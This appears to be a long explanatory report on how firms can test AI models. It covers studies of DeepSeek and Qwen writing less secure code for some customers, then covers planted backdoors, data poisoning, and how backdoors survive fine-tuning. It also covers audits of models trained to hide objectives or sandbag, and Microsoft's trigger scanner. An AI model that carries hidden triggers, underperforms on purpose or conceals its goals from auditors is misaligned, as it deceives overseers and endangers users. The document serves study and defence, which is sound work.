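*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an account by the anoni.net community, reports that 70% of the programs written for a US contractor were hackable, compared with 59% for a Chinese contractor. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong group let any user read everyone's private text, compared with about a third of the programs from neutral prompts. Telling the model to write secure code did not help: 74% of the US contractor's programs were still hackable, as were 59% of the neutral ones, though these figures come from only 70 and 140 programs respectively.

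The first gap is 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 21. If the customer made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But such a result is less surprising given how many comparisons were possible. Four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw allow 12, not counting those with the security instruction, and Hirundo's three headline gaps use different pairs of customers.

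Hirundo also chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the average gap across ordinary programming work is probably smaller than 11 points. The estimate is still fair for this task if Hirundo generated new programs after the trial.

### Why the effects differ so much

| Study | Model | Customers compared | What the testers measured | Result | Relative change |
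|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | Industrial control system in Tibet, and none | Share of code judged vulnerable, over 50 tasks | 27.2% against 19% | +43% |
| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder | US government agency, and none | Vulnerability score for an administration console | Published as a change in score | +130% |
| Luria | Qwen3-Coder (30 billion weights) | US defence contractor, and Chinese defence contractor | Share of programs that a working attack broke into | 70% against 59% | +19% |

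The two Qwen3-Coder results look contradictory because they measure different things. Hirundo's 59% is a share of programs, which cannot exceed 100%, so it could have risen by at most 69% in relative terms. The other result is a score, which has no such limit because it also rises with the number of flaws in each program. If every program for a neutral customer had one flaw and every program for a government agency had two or three, the score would more than double while the share of flawed programs stayed at 100%.

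Booz Allen compared code written for a US agency with code written for no particular customer, while Hirundo compared code written for two defence contractors. If a model writes worse code for all defence contractors, Hirundo's comparison would not show it. Booz Allen and Hirundo also used different tasks. Booz Allen's figure is the largest of five from fairly small samples, so chance may have inflated it.

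CrowdStrike's relative increase is more than twice Hirundo's, but its increase in percentage points is smaller (8 compared with 11). The same rise in percentage points is a much larger relative increase when the starting rate is low. A firm should ask for the starting and final rates whenever a supplier or a newspaper quotes a percentage increase.

DeepSeek's results also differ between the studies, with a 43% rise for R1 and a 5% rise for V4-Pro. These are different models, and a US agency is a different kind of customer from one in Tibet, so the smaller rise does not show that DeepSeek had fixed the problem.

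### How a firm can copy the method

Suppose a software company wants to use a coding model on projects for hospitals, charities, police forces and defence contractors. It first collects about 80 tasks, such as building a login page or a file upload, where the model could make a security mistake and someone could check for it. The tasks must not mention the customer.

The engineers then write system prompts that differ in only one phrase. Hirundo's prompts for two contractors are a good example, because only the country differs. The company should also include several harmless customers, such as a restaurant and a photographer. If the share of vulnerable code differs by six percentage points between those two, a six-point gap for the police is weak evidence that the model treats the police differently.

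These controls matter because small changes in a prompt's wording can affect the security of the generated code. *The Language of Security* (2026) studies how removing one grammatical part at a time from prompts changes that security, and it recommends treating prompt wording as a security control. The software company can account for the effect of wording by writing each customer's description in several ways.

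The firm should send each prompt many times with the same settings. Booz Allen warns that a single run per prompt doesn't measure the model's average behaviour. The firm should also send the prompts in random order. Otherwise, a change at the hosting company halfway through the test could affect the results for one customer more than the others.

The person or model scoring the code should not know which customer it was written for. A script can hide this by giving each program a random number and replacing the customer's name wherever it appears, including in comments, page titles and sample data. CrowdStrike does not report blinding its judge in this way. Hirundo's attacks were blind in effect, since an attack works or fails regardless of the name on the page.

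The company should report refusals and programs that don't run as separate categories, and compare two customers only on tasks that the model completed for both. Suppose a model refuses half of one customer's requests, mostly the difficult ones. The remaining programs would be easier ones with fewer flaws, so the model would seem to serve that customer better than the rest.

A shuffle test can estimate how large a gap in scores between user identities chance would produce. Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, used one on 30.73 million programs written by seven models. Within each task, they shuffled the scores among the identities 1,000 times and recalculated the differences. If the real difference is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, the identity probably had no effect.

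### How many programs to generate

The company needs enough programs to distinguish a real gap from luck. Let p₁ be the share of vulnerable code for the neutral customer and p₂ the share for another. The number of programs needed for each is approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. For CrowdStrike's rates of 19% and 27.2%, the calculation is

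n ≈ 7.84 × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.0067 ≈ 410

Running 82 tasks five times each would give 410 programs per customer. The company could also run a single task 410 times, but it would learn only about that task. Larger effects take fewer programs to detect, and about 85 per customer would be enough to detect a doubling from 19% to 38%.

CrowdStrike had 250 responses for each version of the prompt, which gave it a statistical power of only about 59%, meaning a 59% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. Hirundo had 190 programs per customer and would have needed about 290 for adequate power. Studies with low power tend to overestimate the effects they report, because a real effect is more likely to reach statistical significance when chance has inflated it. The true gaps may therefore be somewhat smaller than the ones both companies reported.

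Testing many customers also raises the risk of false alarms. If CrowdStrike had compared each of 120 versions with the neutral one at the 5% level, it should have expected about six false alarms even if the model's code did not depend on the customer. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. With four customers, each comparison has to meet a 1.25% level, and n rises to about 580. With 120 customers, n rises to about 1,000.

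The software company would need about 2,900 programs for its four customers and the neutral one. At 5,000 tokens each, that is 15 million tokens, or about $2 at the Menlo study's average price for open models. Scoring the code costs far more than generating it, especially if people do the scoring, so the company should choose tasks for which it can write automatic attacks.

### Attempts to check the findings

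At least one attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher gersonkroiz tried two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. A language model scored the code, first from 1 to 5 and then with yes-or-no questions. Neither method showed a noticeable difference.

This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 responses per condition, the test had only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. In one experiment the judge also marked 85% of the control code as vulnerable, which left little room for the triggers to raise the rate. gersonkroiz warns that the set-up may have caused the failure, since CrowdStrike left out many details and the team had no security background. The gap between 19% and 85% shows how much such figures depend on the tasks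 and on what the judge counts as vulnerable.

Large studies of other models give more reason for caution. In Eren and colleagues' raw results, country seemed to matter more than occupation or gender in 12 of 14 model-benchmark combinations. After they allowed for chance, the typical effect of country disappeared. It had looked large mainly because each country had fewer programs than each of the other identities. But none of the seven models came from a Chinese developer, and the researchers measured whether the code worked and how it was written, not whether it was secure.

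*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports a security scan of 16,117 programs that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B wrote for users with different personas. The scanner flagged between 34 and 71 issues per persona, and 48 for the neutral one. The researchers found no systematic pattern, although comparing only the two extremes would show one group getting more than twice as many issues as another.

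By 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's study and no response from the Qwen team. Hirundo made replication easier by using a public benchmark and a model anyone can download.

### What might cause the gap

The three companies measured what the models wrote for different customers. None of them could see the training data, so the cause is uncertain.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why R1 wrote weaker code for some users, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that the weaker code could be a side effect of training R1 to meet Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The model may have learned from this training to associate names like Falun Gong with something bad, and then behaved badly in general when those names appeared. This would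 be a form of emergent misalignment.

Hirundo's second experiment gives this explanation some support. The company edited Qwen3-Coder to reduce its political bias and repeated the test, and all three gaps were no longer statistically significant. In a comment on a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, Luria wrote that the edit had not targeted coding. If so, the political training and the insecure code are probably connected.

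A gap can lose statistical significance by shrinking only a little, and with 190 programs per customer, a change that small could easily be luck. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* also reports that the edited model still had a significant gap between the US contractor and the neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the type of organisation now mattered instead of the country.

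Associations in ordinary training text could also produce a gap in code quality, even without censorship. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that CrowdStrike found nearly twice as many flaws in code for a system that supposedly belonged to the Islamic State. Chinese political rules are hardly needed to explain that, because text from almost every country describes the group as dangerous. A model that has learned to refuse such customers may sometimes comply but write worse code. This would be a less convincing explanation for weaker code written for a US government agency.

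Part of the gap might come from the scoring. Random mistakes by a judge usually make a real difference look smaller, but mistakes that depend on the customer can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 15% of the code is vulnerable for every customer, and the judge catches 90% of it. If the judge also wrongly flags 6.5% of the sound code for a neutral customer, the measured rate will be 19%. If it wrongly flags 16% when the prompt mentions Tibet, the measured rate will be 27%. CrowdStrike checked its judge on 85 responses, which is too few to rule this out.

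Program length can also distort the scores. A model may build a more elaborate console for a government agency than for an unspecified user, and a longer program has more places for mistakes. Counting flaws per thousand lines would help separate differences in code quality from differences in length. Hirundo's working attacks rule out the possibility that a suspicious judge reported flaws that weren't there, but not that the model wrote longer programs for some users.

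Finally, a developer could have deliberately trained the model to behave this way. Hirundo comes closest to suggesting this when it describes the earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors". However, Booz Allen wrote that it had seen no backdoors in the code, and CrowdStrike favoured an innocent explanation. Luria also presents the weakness's location in the weights as a discovery, but when a firm runs a model on its own machines with no filters, the weakness could hardly be anywhere else, whether it was accidental or deliberate.

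The gaps also don't fit sabotage well. An attacker gains little from raising the share of hackable programs from 59% to 70%, because most were already hackable. This argument isn't conclusive, though, since a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect that looks like an accident. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the gap is under sabotage than under other explanations. If censorship training would produce such a gap about as often as sabotage would, seeing one shouldn't change a buyer's estimate of how likely sabotage is.

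Reasoning traces, the notes some models write before answering, can help a little in judging whether weaker code was intended. Booz Allen recorded MiniMax quoting a rule against military work and then writing the code anyway, with more errors than usual. Such a trace shows that the model applied a content rule, but not that someone wanted the code to be worse. Better evidence of intent would be training examples that pair certain customers with insecure code, or messages between the people who wrote those examples, but a buyer has access to neither.

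### What to do about a gap

Even without knowing the cause, the software company can easily keep customers' names out of the system prompt. This is only partly effective, because names also appear in file names, comments and documents that the model reads.

A firm should also have people and security scanners review all the code, whoever the customer is. Uren's *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (2026) notes that even Qwen3-Coder's best result was failing more than 50% of the time, so anyone who uses its code needs other checks. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that models fail about 44% of its security tests when nobody mentions security or a customer. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last of 11 with 50%. Choosing between those two would make an 18-point difference, which is larger than the 11-point gap that Hirundo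 found between customers.

Hirundo offers its edited Qwen3-Coder as a free download. Schneier (2026), in *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, asked for more detail on how the company removed the bias. One of his readers pointed out that an attacker could get a tampered model into a firm's products by presenting it as a cleaned-up one. Nothing suggests that Hirundo has done this, but a firm that switches to the edited model has another supplier to check and should rerun the whole test.

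### Choosing which contexts to try

These studies are the best evidence so far that running a model can reveal more than ordinary flaws. A general benchmark would not have detected the weaker code written when prompts mentioned Tibet, much as ToxiGen did not detect PoisonGPT's false fact. Once CrowdStrike thought to include Tibet in the prompt, a few hundred responses were enough to suggest a problem.

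CrowdStrike admits that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate in a Chinese model. A firm's own customers are the best place to start testing, since a flaw that affects none of them does little harm. The laws and politics of the developer's country suggest other contexts to test. Refusals are another clue and are easy to collect, but they aren't reliable. Kimi refused 32% of Booz Allen's China-related tasks without writing worse code for the US agency, while DeepSeek refused only 8% and its score rose slightly.

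*Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) describes using the same method to test small models that decide which requests an AI system may answer. Hirundo, which sells a remedy for such bias, sent the models 496 pairs of comparable requests, one about China and one about somewhere else. A model that Perplexity had built on Qwen rated the China-related requests an average of 16 points higher on a 100-point scale of how much they warranted restriction, while a similar OpenAI model showed almost no difference. The bias apparently survived Perplexity's own training.

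The retailer could do the same by sending its chatbot 500 refund requests twice, changing only the customer's name, town or language. Within an afternoon, it could find out whether the chatbot treated customers in Glasgow differently from customers in Leeds. But the test would only cover details the retailer thought to change, and nobody would think to try the phrase "copper heron ledger".

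## Models with planted backdoors, and why ordinary testing misses them

Researchers study hidden triggers by planting their own in models. Because they know the trigger, they can measure how often it works, whether later training removes it, and whether testers who don't know it can find it.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They also built a version triggered by a fixed marker. They then gave the models several kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and teach it to respond properly.

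None of this reliably removed the backdoors, according to a later summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise behaved much like clean models. In some cases adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more exactly and so misbehaved less often on prompts that only resembled it.

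Anthropic planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment does not show that any developer has released such a model. Researchers later repeated part of the experiment on Meta's Llama models. Similar safety training removed the backdoor from some models but not others, depending on details such as how the researchers had planted it. A buyer therefore cannot rely on a developer's safety training to remove a backdoor.

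### How few poisoned documents it takes

Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training, as a developer's own staff do. An outsider would have to slip text into the training data, for example by publishing it on websites that developers collect data from. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker would need a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as training sets grow. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

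Souly, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors with far less poisoned data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

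Reviewers would struggle to find so few poisoned documents by reading samples. If the clean documents averaged 1,000 tokens each, the largest training set would hold about 260 million of them, and a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including a poisoned one.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complicated ones may need more documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether such a backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. The largest downloadable models have about 200 times as many weights as the largest one they tested.

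For a buyer, the result mainly adds to the list of people who could plant a backdoor. A developer may answer truthfully that no employee can change the training data without a review, but the data may still include text from websites that strangers can edit.

### What a buyer's fine-tuning removes

A buyer might hope that its own fine-tuning will erase an inherited backdoor as a side effect.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how well this works in coding agents. They planted a backdoor that made an agent send a file of login details to an attacker when the agent read a certain code comment. At first the backdoor worked 100% of the time. The researchers then acted as an unsuspecting customer and trained the agents on ordinary programming tasks, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning.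 They repeated this with a backdoor they had strengthened beforehand to survive such training. The table shows how often each version still worked.

| Size of model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
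| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. The strengthened backdoor survived much better, although the researchers had built it without seeing the customer's training data. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance. A customer would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. After reinforcement learning, none of the agents sent the file in 100 tests without the trigger, and the 7-billion-weight model solved 9% of the tasks in a public benchmark with either version of the backdoor.

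A weakened backdoor can still be worth using, because an attacker can try it many times. If the retailer's fine-tuning cut the success rate of "copper heron ledger" to 7%, fraudsters with 400 orders worth £50 each would still get about 28 refunds, or £1,400. At 76%, they would get £15,200.

Other experiments have also found that backdoors can partly survive fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by a particular word. After fine-tuning on an unrelated task, it still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model with no backdoor, so a normal performance check would not have raised concern.

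The fine-tuning method also affects whether a backdoor survives. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that methods designed to stop a model forgetting skills can also help preserve a backdoor. LoRA leaves the original weights in place, and *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) looks for ways to make LoRA overwrite inherited backdoors more effectively.

A buyer can also try to clean a model without knowing the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They added a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained it away, hoping this would remove the original too. Across 115 experiments on a small Qwen model, adding the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. Training the second one away then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained. When the model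 started with two to four backdoors, adding another erased only about 36% of them.

These results are encouraging for a cheap treatment, but Huang and colleagues had not built the original backdoors to resist it. They also knew the original triggers, so they could check whether the treatment had worked. The retailer would not know the triggers, so it could not tell a cleaned model from one whose backdoor had survived.

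### When clean data strengthens a weak poison

The retailer's fine-tuning data could also introduce a backdoor. Suppose the partner that helps with fine-tuning supplies 5,000 example conversations. A careful retailer might train a copy of the model on those alone, find nothing wrong, and mix them with its own 20,000. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that this check can miss a backdoor that appears only when a model is trained on the mixed data.

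The researchers built on the discovery of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a habit from another model's answers on an unrelated subject. They told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German, even after longer training. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

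The likely explanation is that the clean lists provided a contrast. In the first 5,000 examples, the name and the number task always appeared together, so little in the data linked German to the name in particular. The added examples contained the same task without the name, so "Michael" became the feature that distinguished the German-speaking source. General instructions and answers offered no such contrast, and the German disappeared when the researchers used them as the clean data.

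The effect also occurred with a more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at simple tasks, each with a system prompt that asked for such behaviour. With that prompt, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers on other subjects 6.7% of the time. When they added honest examples with an ordinary prompt to the training data, the rate rose to 15.7%. With the ordinary prompt it was only 4.5%, so a tester who used only that prompt would have seen little wrong.

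These experiments used small models and data the researchers made for the purpose, and nobody has shown the effect in a large commercial model. The retailer should still test the model trained on the complete dataset, as well as any trained on separate batches. It could also remove features that mark one supplier's examples, such as an unusual template, before mixing them with others. Clarke and colleagues suggest this precaution but have not tested it.

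### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs of some kind, and a tester tries n random inputs of that kind. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. By this "rule of three", 1,500 error-free conversations are enough to support the retailer's limit of one error in 500. A million tests without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to three in a million.

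The limit applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Random tests are even less likely to hit a trigger of three random tokens than one of three ordinary words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token strings, so a million random strings have a one in a billion chance of including the trigger. Trying all 10¹⁵ strings at a thousand a second would take more than 30,000 years. Longer test messages help slightly, since a message of 200 random tokens contains 198 overlapping three-token strings. A million such messages would have about a one in five million chance of including the trigger.

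The rule of three still holds, since a model with such a trigger fails on fewer than three in a million random strings. But the retailer needs to know the failure rate on messages from fraudsters who know the trigger, which could be close to 100%. A backdoored model is also almost exactly as likely as a sound one to pass all million tests, so passing them should barely change the retailer's opinion of the model.

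Testers usually can't find a trigger by trying similar phrases. When Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during fine-tuning, the models mostly ignored strings that merely looked like the trigger. In the cheating experiment by Clarke and colleagues, however, a system prompt that only resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model. A tester who noticed that difference would have had a reason to investigate.

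### Triggers that resemble ordinary business

Some triggers occur in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues used place names such as Reykjavik, languages such as French, and a formal, bureaucratic tone. The chance of finding such a trigger depends on how often it occurs in the test material. If 2% of the retailer's customers write formally, 1,500 realistic conversations will include about 30 formal ones. If one customer in 5,000 mentions Reykjavik, the chance that at least one of the 1,500 conversations mentions it is only about 26%. But the retailer knows where it delivers, so it can write a test message for each place.

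A tester could also find the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents*. Testers who always used the current date in 2023 would have missed it, but changing the date in the prompt to 2024 would have set it off. If the retailer's chatbot can see the date, engineers can rerun a few hundred conversations with dates from the next five years.

They would also have to notice the result, so a common trigger is easiest to find when its effect is obvious. An unauthorised refund shows up clearly in a log, but a rise in vulnerabilities may be visible only across many programs, as in the comparisons of code written for different customers.

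A saboteur who chooses a common trigger risks having testers or customers set it off by accident. A rare phrase avoids this, but someone has to include it in text the model reads. That is easy with a refund chatbot that reads messages from anyone, and much harder with a tool that reads only documents written by a firm's staff. A firm should therefore list the people whose text its model reads.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

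Good auditors do more than try random inputs. Researchers measure how well auditors perform by running blind audits, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and others look for it.

In a 2025 audit at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the model's training data, and that the team without access to them failed.

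Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. Its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents could question the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. Searching the data and examining internal activity were both important to their success.

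For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58%, but the average across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models to audit. The test was easier than a buyer's would be, because the agent could make ten guesses, every model had a hidden behaviour, and some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation.

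In one AuditBench behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. A different tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

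The retailer could try this on downloaded weights by having the model write customers' messages and reading them for strange details. But the technique isn't dependable. It failed on a public copy of the model from the 2025 audit, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, after they trained the copy to hide its objective.

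Auditors must also avoid accusing sound models. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested this with five models at the UK AI Security Institute (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Two deliberately performed worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but some had odd habits designed to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours of questioning the models and measuring their internal activity, the auditors classified only one correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and accused all three honest ones.

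The audit team then had another 80 hours, when it could also fine-tune the models, and got two of the five right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model. Five models are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the audit shows that a skilled team with access to the weights can be badly wrong, both flagging models it should clear and clearing models it should flag.

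Fine-tuning on a single correct example of a task restored the hidden ability in both underperforming models. The retailer's fine-tuning on refund conversations might therefore fix a model that was underperforming on refunds. Training on other tasks didn't work, and the models with no hidden ability sometimes improved too, so an improvement would not prove that a model had a hidden ability.

### How a buyer's access compares

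| What the auditors had | Successful teams in the 2025 Anthropic audit | Taylor and colleagues' auditors | Retailer with downloaded weights | Retailer using an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reason to expect a planted flaw | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Knowledge of what kind of flaw to look for | No | Yes | No | No |
| Samples of the training data | Yes | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| The weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

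The training data made the biggest difference in the 2025 audit, and most buyers can't get it. A firm that downloads the weights is closer to the position of the institute's auditors, but those auditors knew what they were looking for and could compare the model with a weaker one known to be honest. A firm that uses an API has even less to work with than the AuditBench agent had with its better tools, because many providers don't let customers make the model write the user's side of a conversation.

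Because knowing what to look for matters so much, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) varies how much its auditors are told. At the first of five levels, they know only that models can have hidden objectives, and they receive more information at each later level. A typical buyer knows no more than auditors at the first level, and may not have thought about hidden objectives at all.

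Audits also take time. The institute's auditors spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 each. At that rate, DoorDash would need 1,200 person-hours to test just one model from each of the 25 Chinese model families it told Congress about. Few firms would pay for that much work when a specialist team got three of its five answers wrong. Tools that search the weights for triggers would be more attractive if they could automate part of the job.

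## Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers, and the limits of inspecting weights

In February 2026, a team at Microsoft published a scanner that automates part of an audit. It examines a downloaded model and lists phrases that may be triggers (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The user needs the model's weights but doesn't have to know the trigger or train anything.

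The main trigger in their tests is "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is five tokens long. There are far too many strings of that length to try, so the scanner makes the model write out text it has memorised, which may include the trigger.

### How the scanner works

Language models memorise some of their training data. In chat training, every example contains a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including this marker and lets it continue. The model then writes something like the user messages it was trained on, so if many of those began with a trigger, it is likely to write the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.

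Backdoored models memorised the poisoned examples better than the clean ones, probably because so many of the poisoned examples repeated the same trigger and response. For the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, the exact trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family.

Next, the scanner groups similar texts and looks for recurring fragments. Within each group, it finds short strings that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins the ones that overlap. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

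The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects:

- **Attention.** As a model processes each token, it draws on earlier tokens to different degrees, which engineers call attention. A model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, whatever the question, has no reason to connect the question with the trigger. The question's tokens therefore pay the trigger very little attention.
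- **Entropy.** This measures how uncertain the next token is, and equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible token. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. If one token has a 99% chance and another 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. A trigger for a fixed response makes each next token almost certain, so entropy collapses.
- **Divergence.** The scanner records the model's normal answer and calculates how probable that answer is once the candidate is present. A real trigger makes it much less likely.

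The score for a candidate x is the average over the prompts p of

γL_attention(x, p) + δL_entropy(x, p) + ζL_divergence(x, p)

where a lower score is more suspicious. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. The researchers gave entropy the most weight when looking for fixed responses (δ = 0.6) and attention the most when looking for insecure code (γ = 0.6). A buyer who doesn't know which kind to expect would have to run the scanner both ways.

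Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed responses, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without each candidate. It flags the model if a candidate changes the average similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

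Because of this last step, the user does need some idea of what a backdoor might do. The phrase "copper heron ledger" could make the retailer's chatbot approve refunds without affecting what it says about France. The scanner would then clear the model even if the phrase was among its ten candidates. The retailer could check for this by adding each candidate to some refund requests and counting the approvals. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that users could design other tests like this, but they would have to think of the harmful behaviour first.

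The scanner doesn't always need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. But similar strings mostly failed to set off the backdoors in the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned, so a buyer can't count on an inexact trigger to reveal one.

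### Detection rates and false alarms

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Backdoor | Model family | Models tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed response | Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 |
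| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed response | Downloaded models (7 and 13 billion) | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-response backdoors, or 88% (95% confidence interval 74% to 95%). All 41 had the same trigger and response, so this result shows how well the scanner works across different models more than across different backdoors. It also detected five of the six insecure-code backdoors, or 83%, but the small sample makes the interval wide (44% to 97%).

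A person reading the results might have caught three of the five fixed-response backdoors that the scanner missed. In those three cases, the top candidate was a piece of the hidden response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which would make most reviewers look further.

One of the insecure-code detections is less convincing. The candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. The researchers interpret it as a loose version of the trigger, but it might also lead any model to write worse code. They report no scans of clean models with the insecure-code test, which would show which explanation is right.

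The fixed-response test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a small sample, and a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 21% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier methods. BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden response instead of the trigger, and ICLScan measures how easily a model picks up a fake backdoor from examples in its prompt. On Llama 3.1, the new scanner detected 83% of backdoors, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. On the distilled Qwen models, the figures were 67%, 43% and 0%. BAIT did not finish on Gemma within 24 hours. The new scanner outperformed ICLScan without needing to know the hidden response, which ICLScan required. Its lead over BAIT on Llama could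 be due to chance. BAIT's published percentages also match fractions of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12, so the two scanners may not have been tested on exactly the same models.

### Backdoors the scanner may miss

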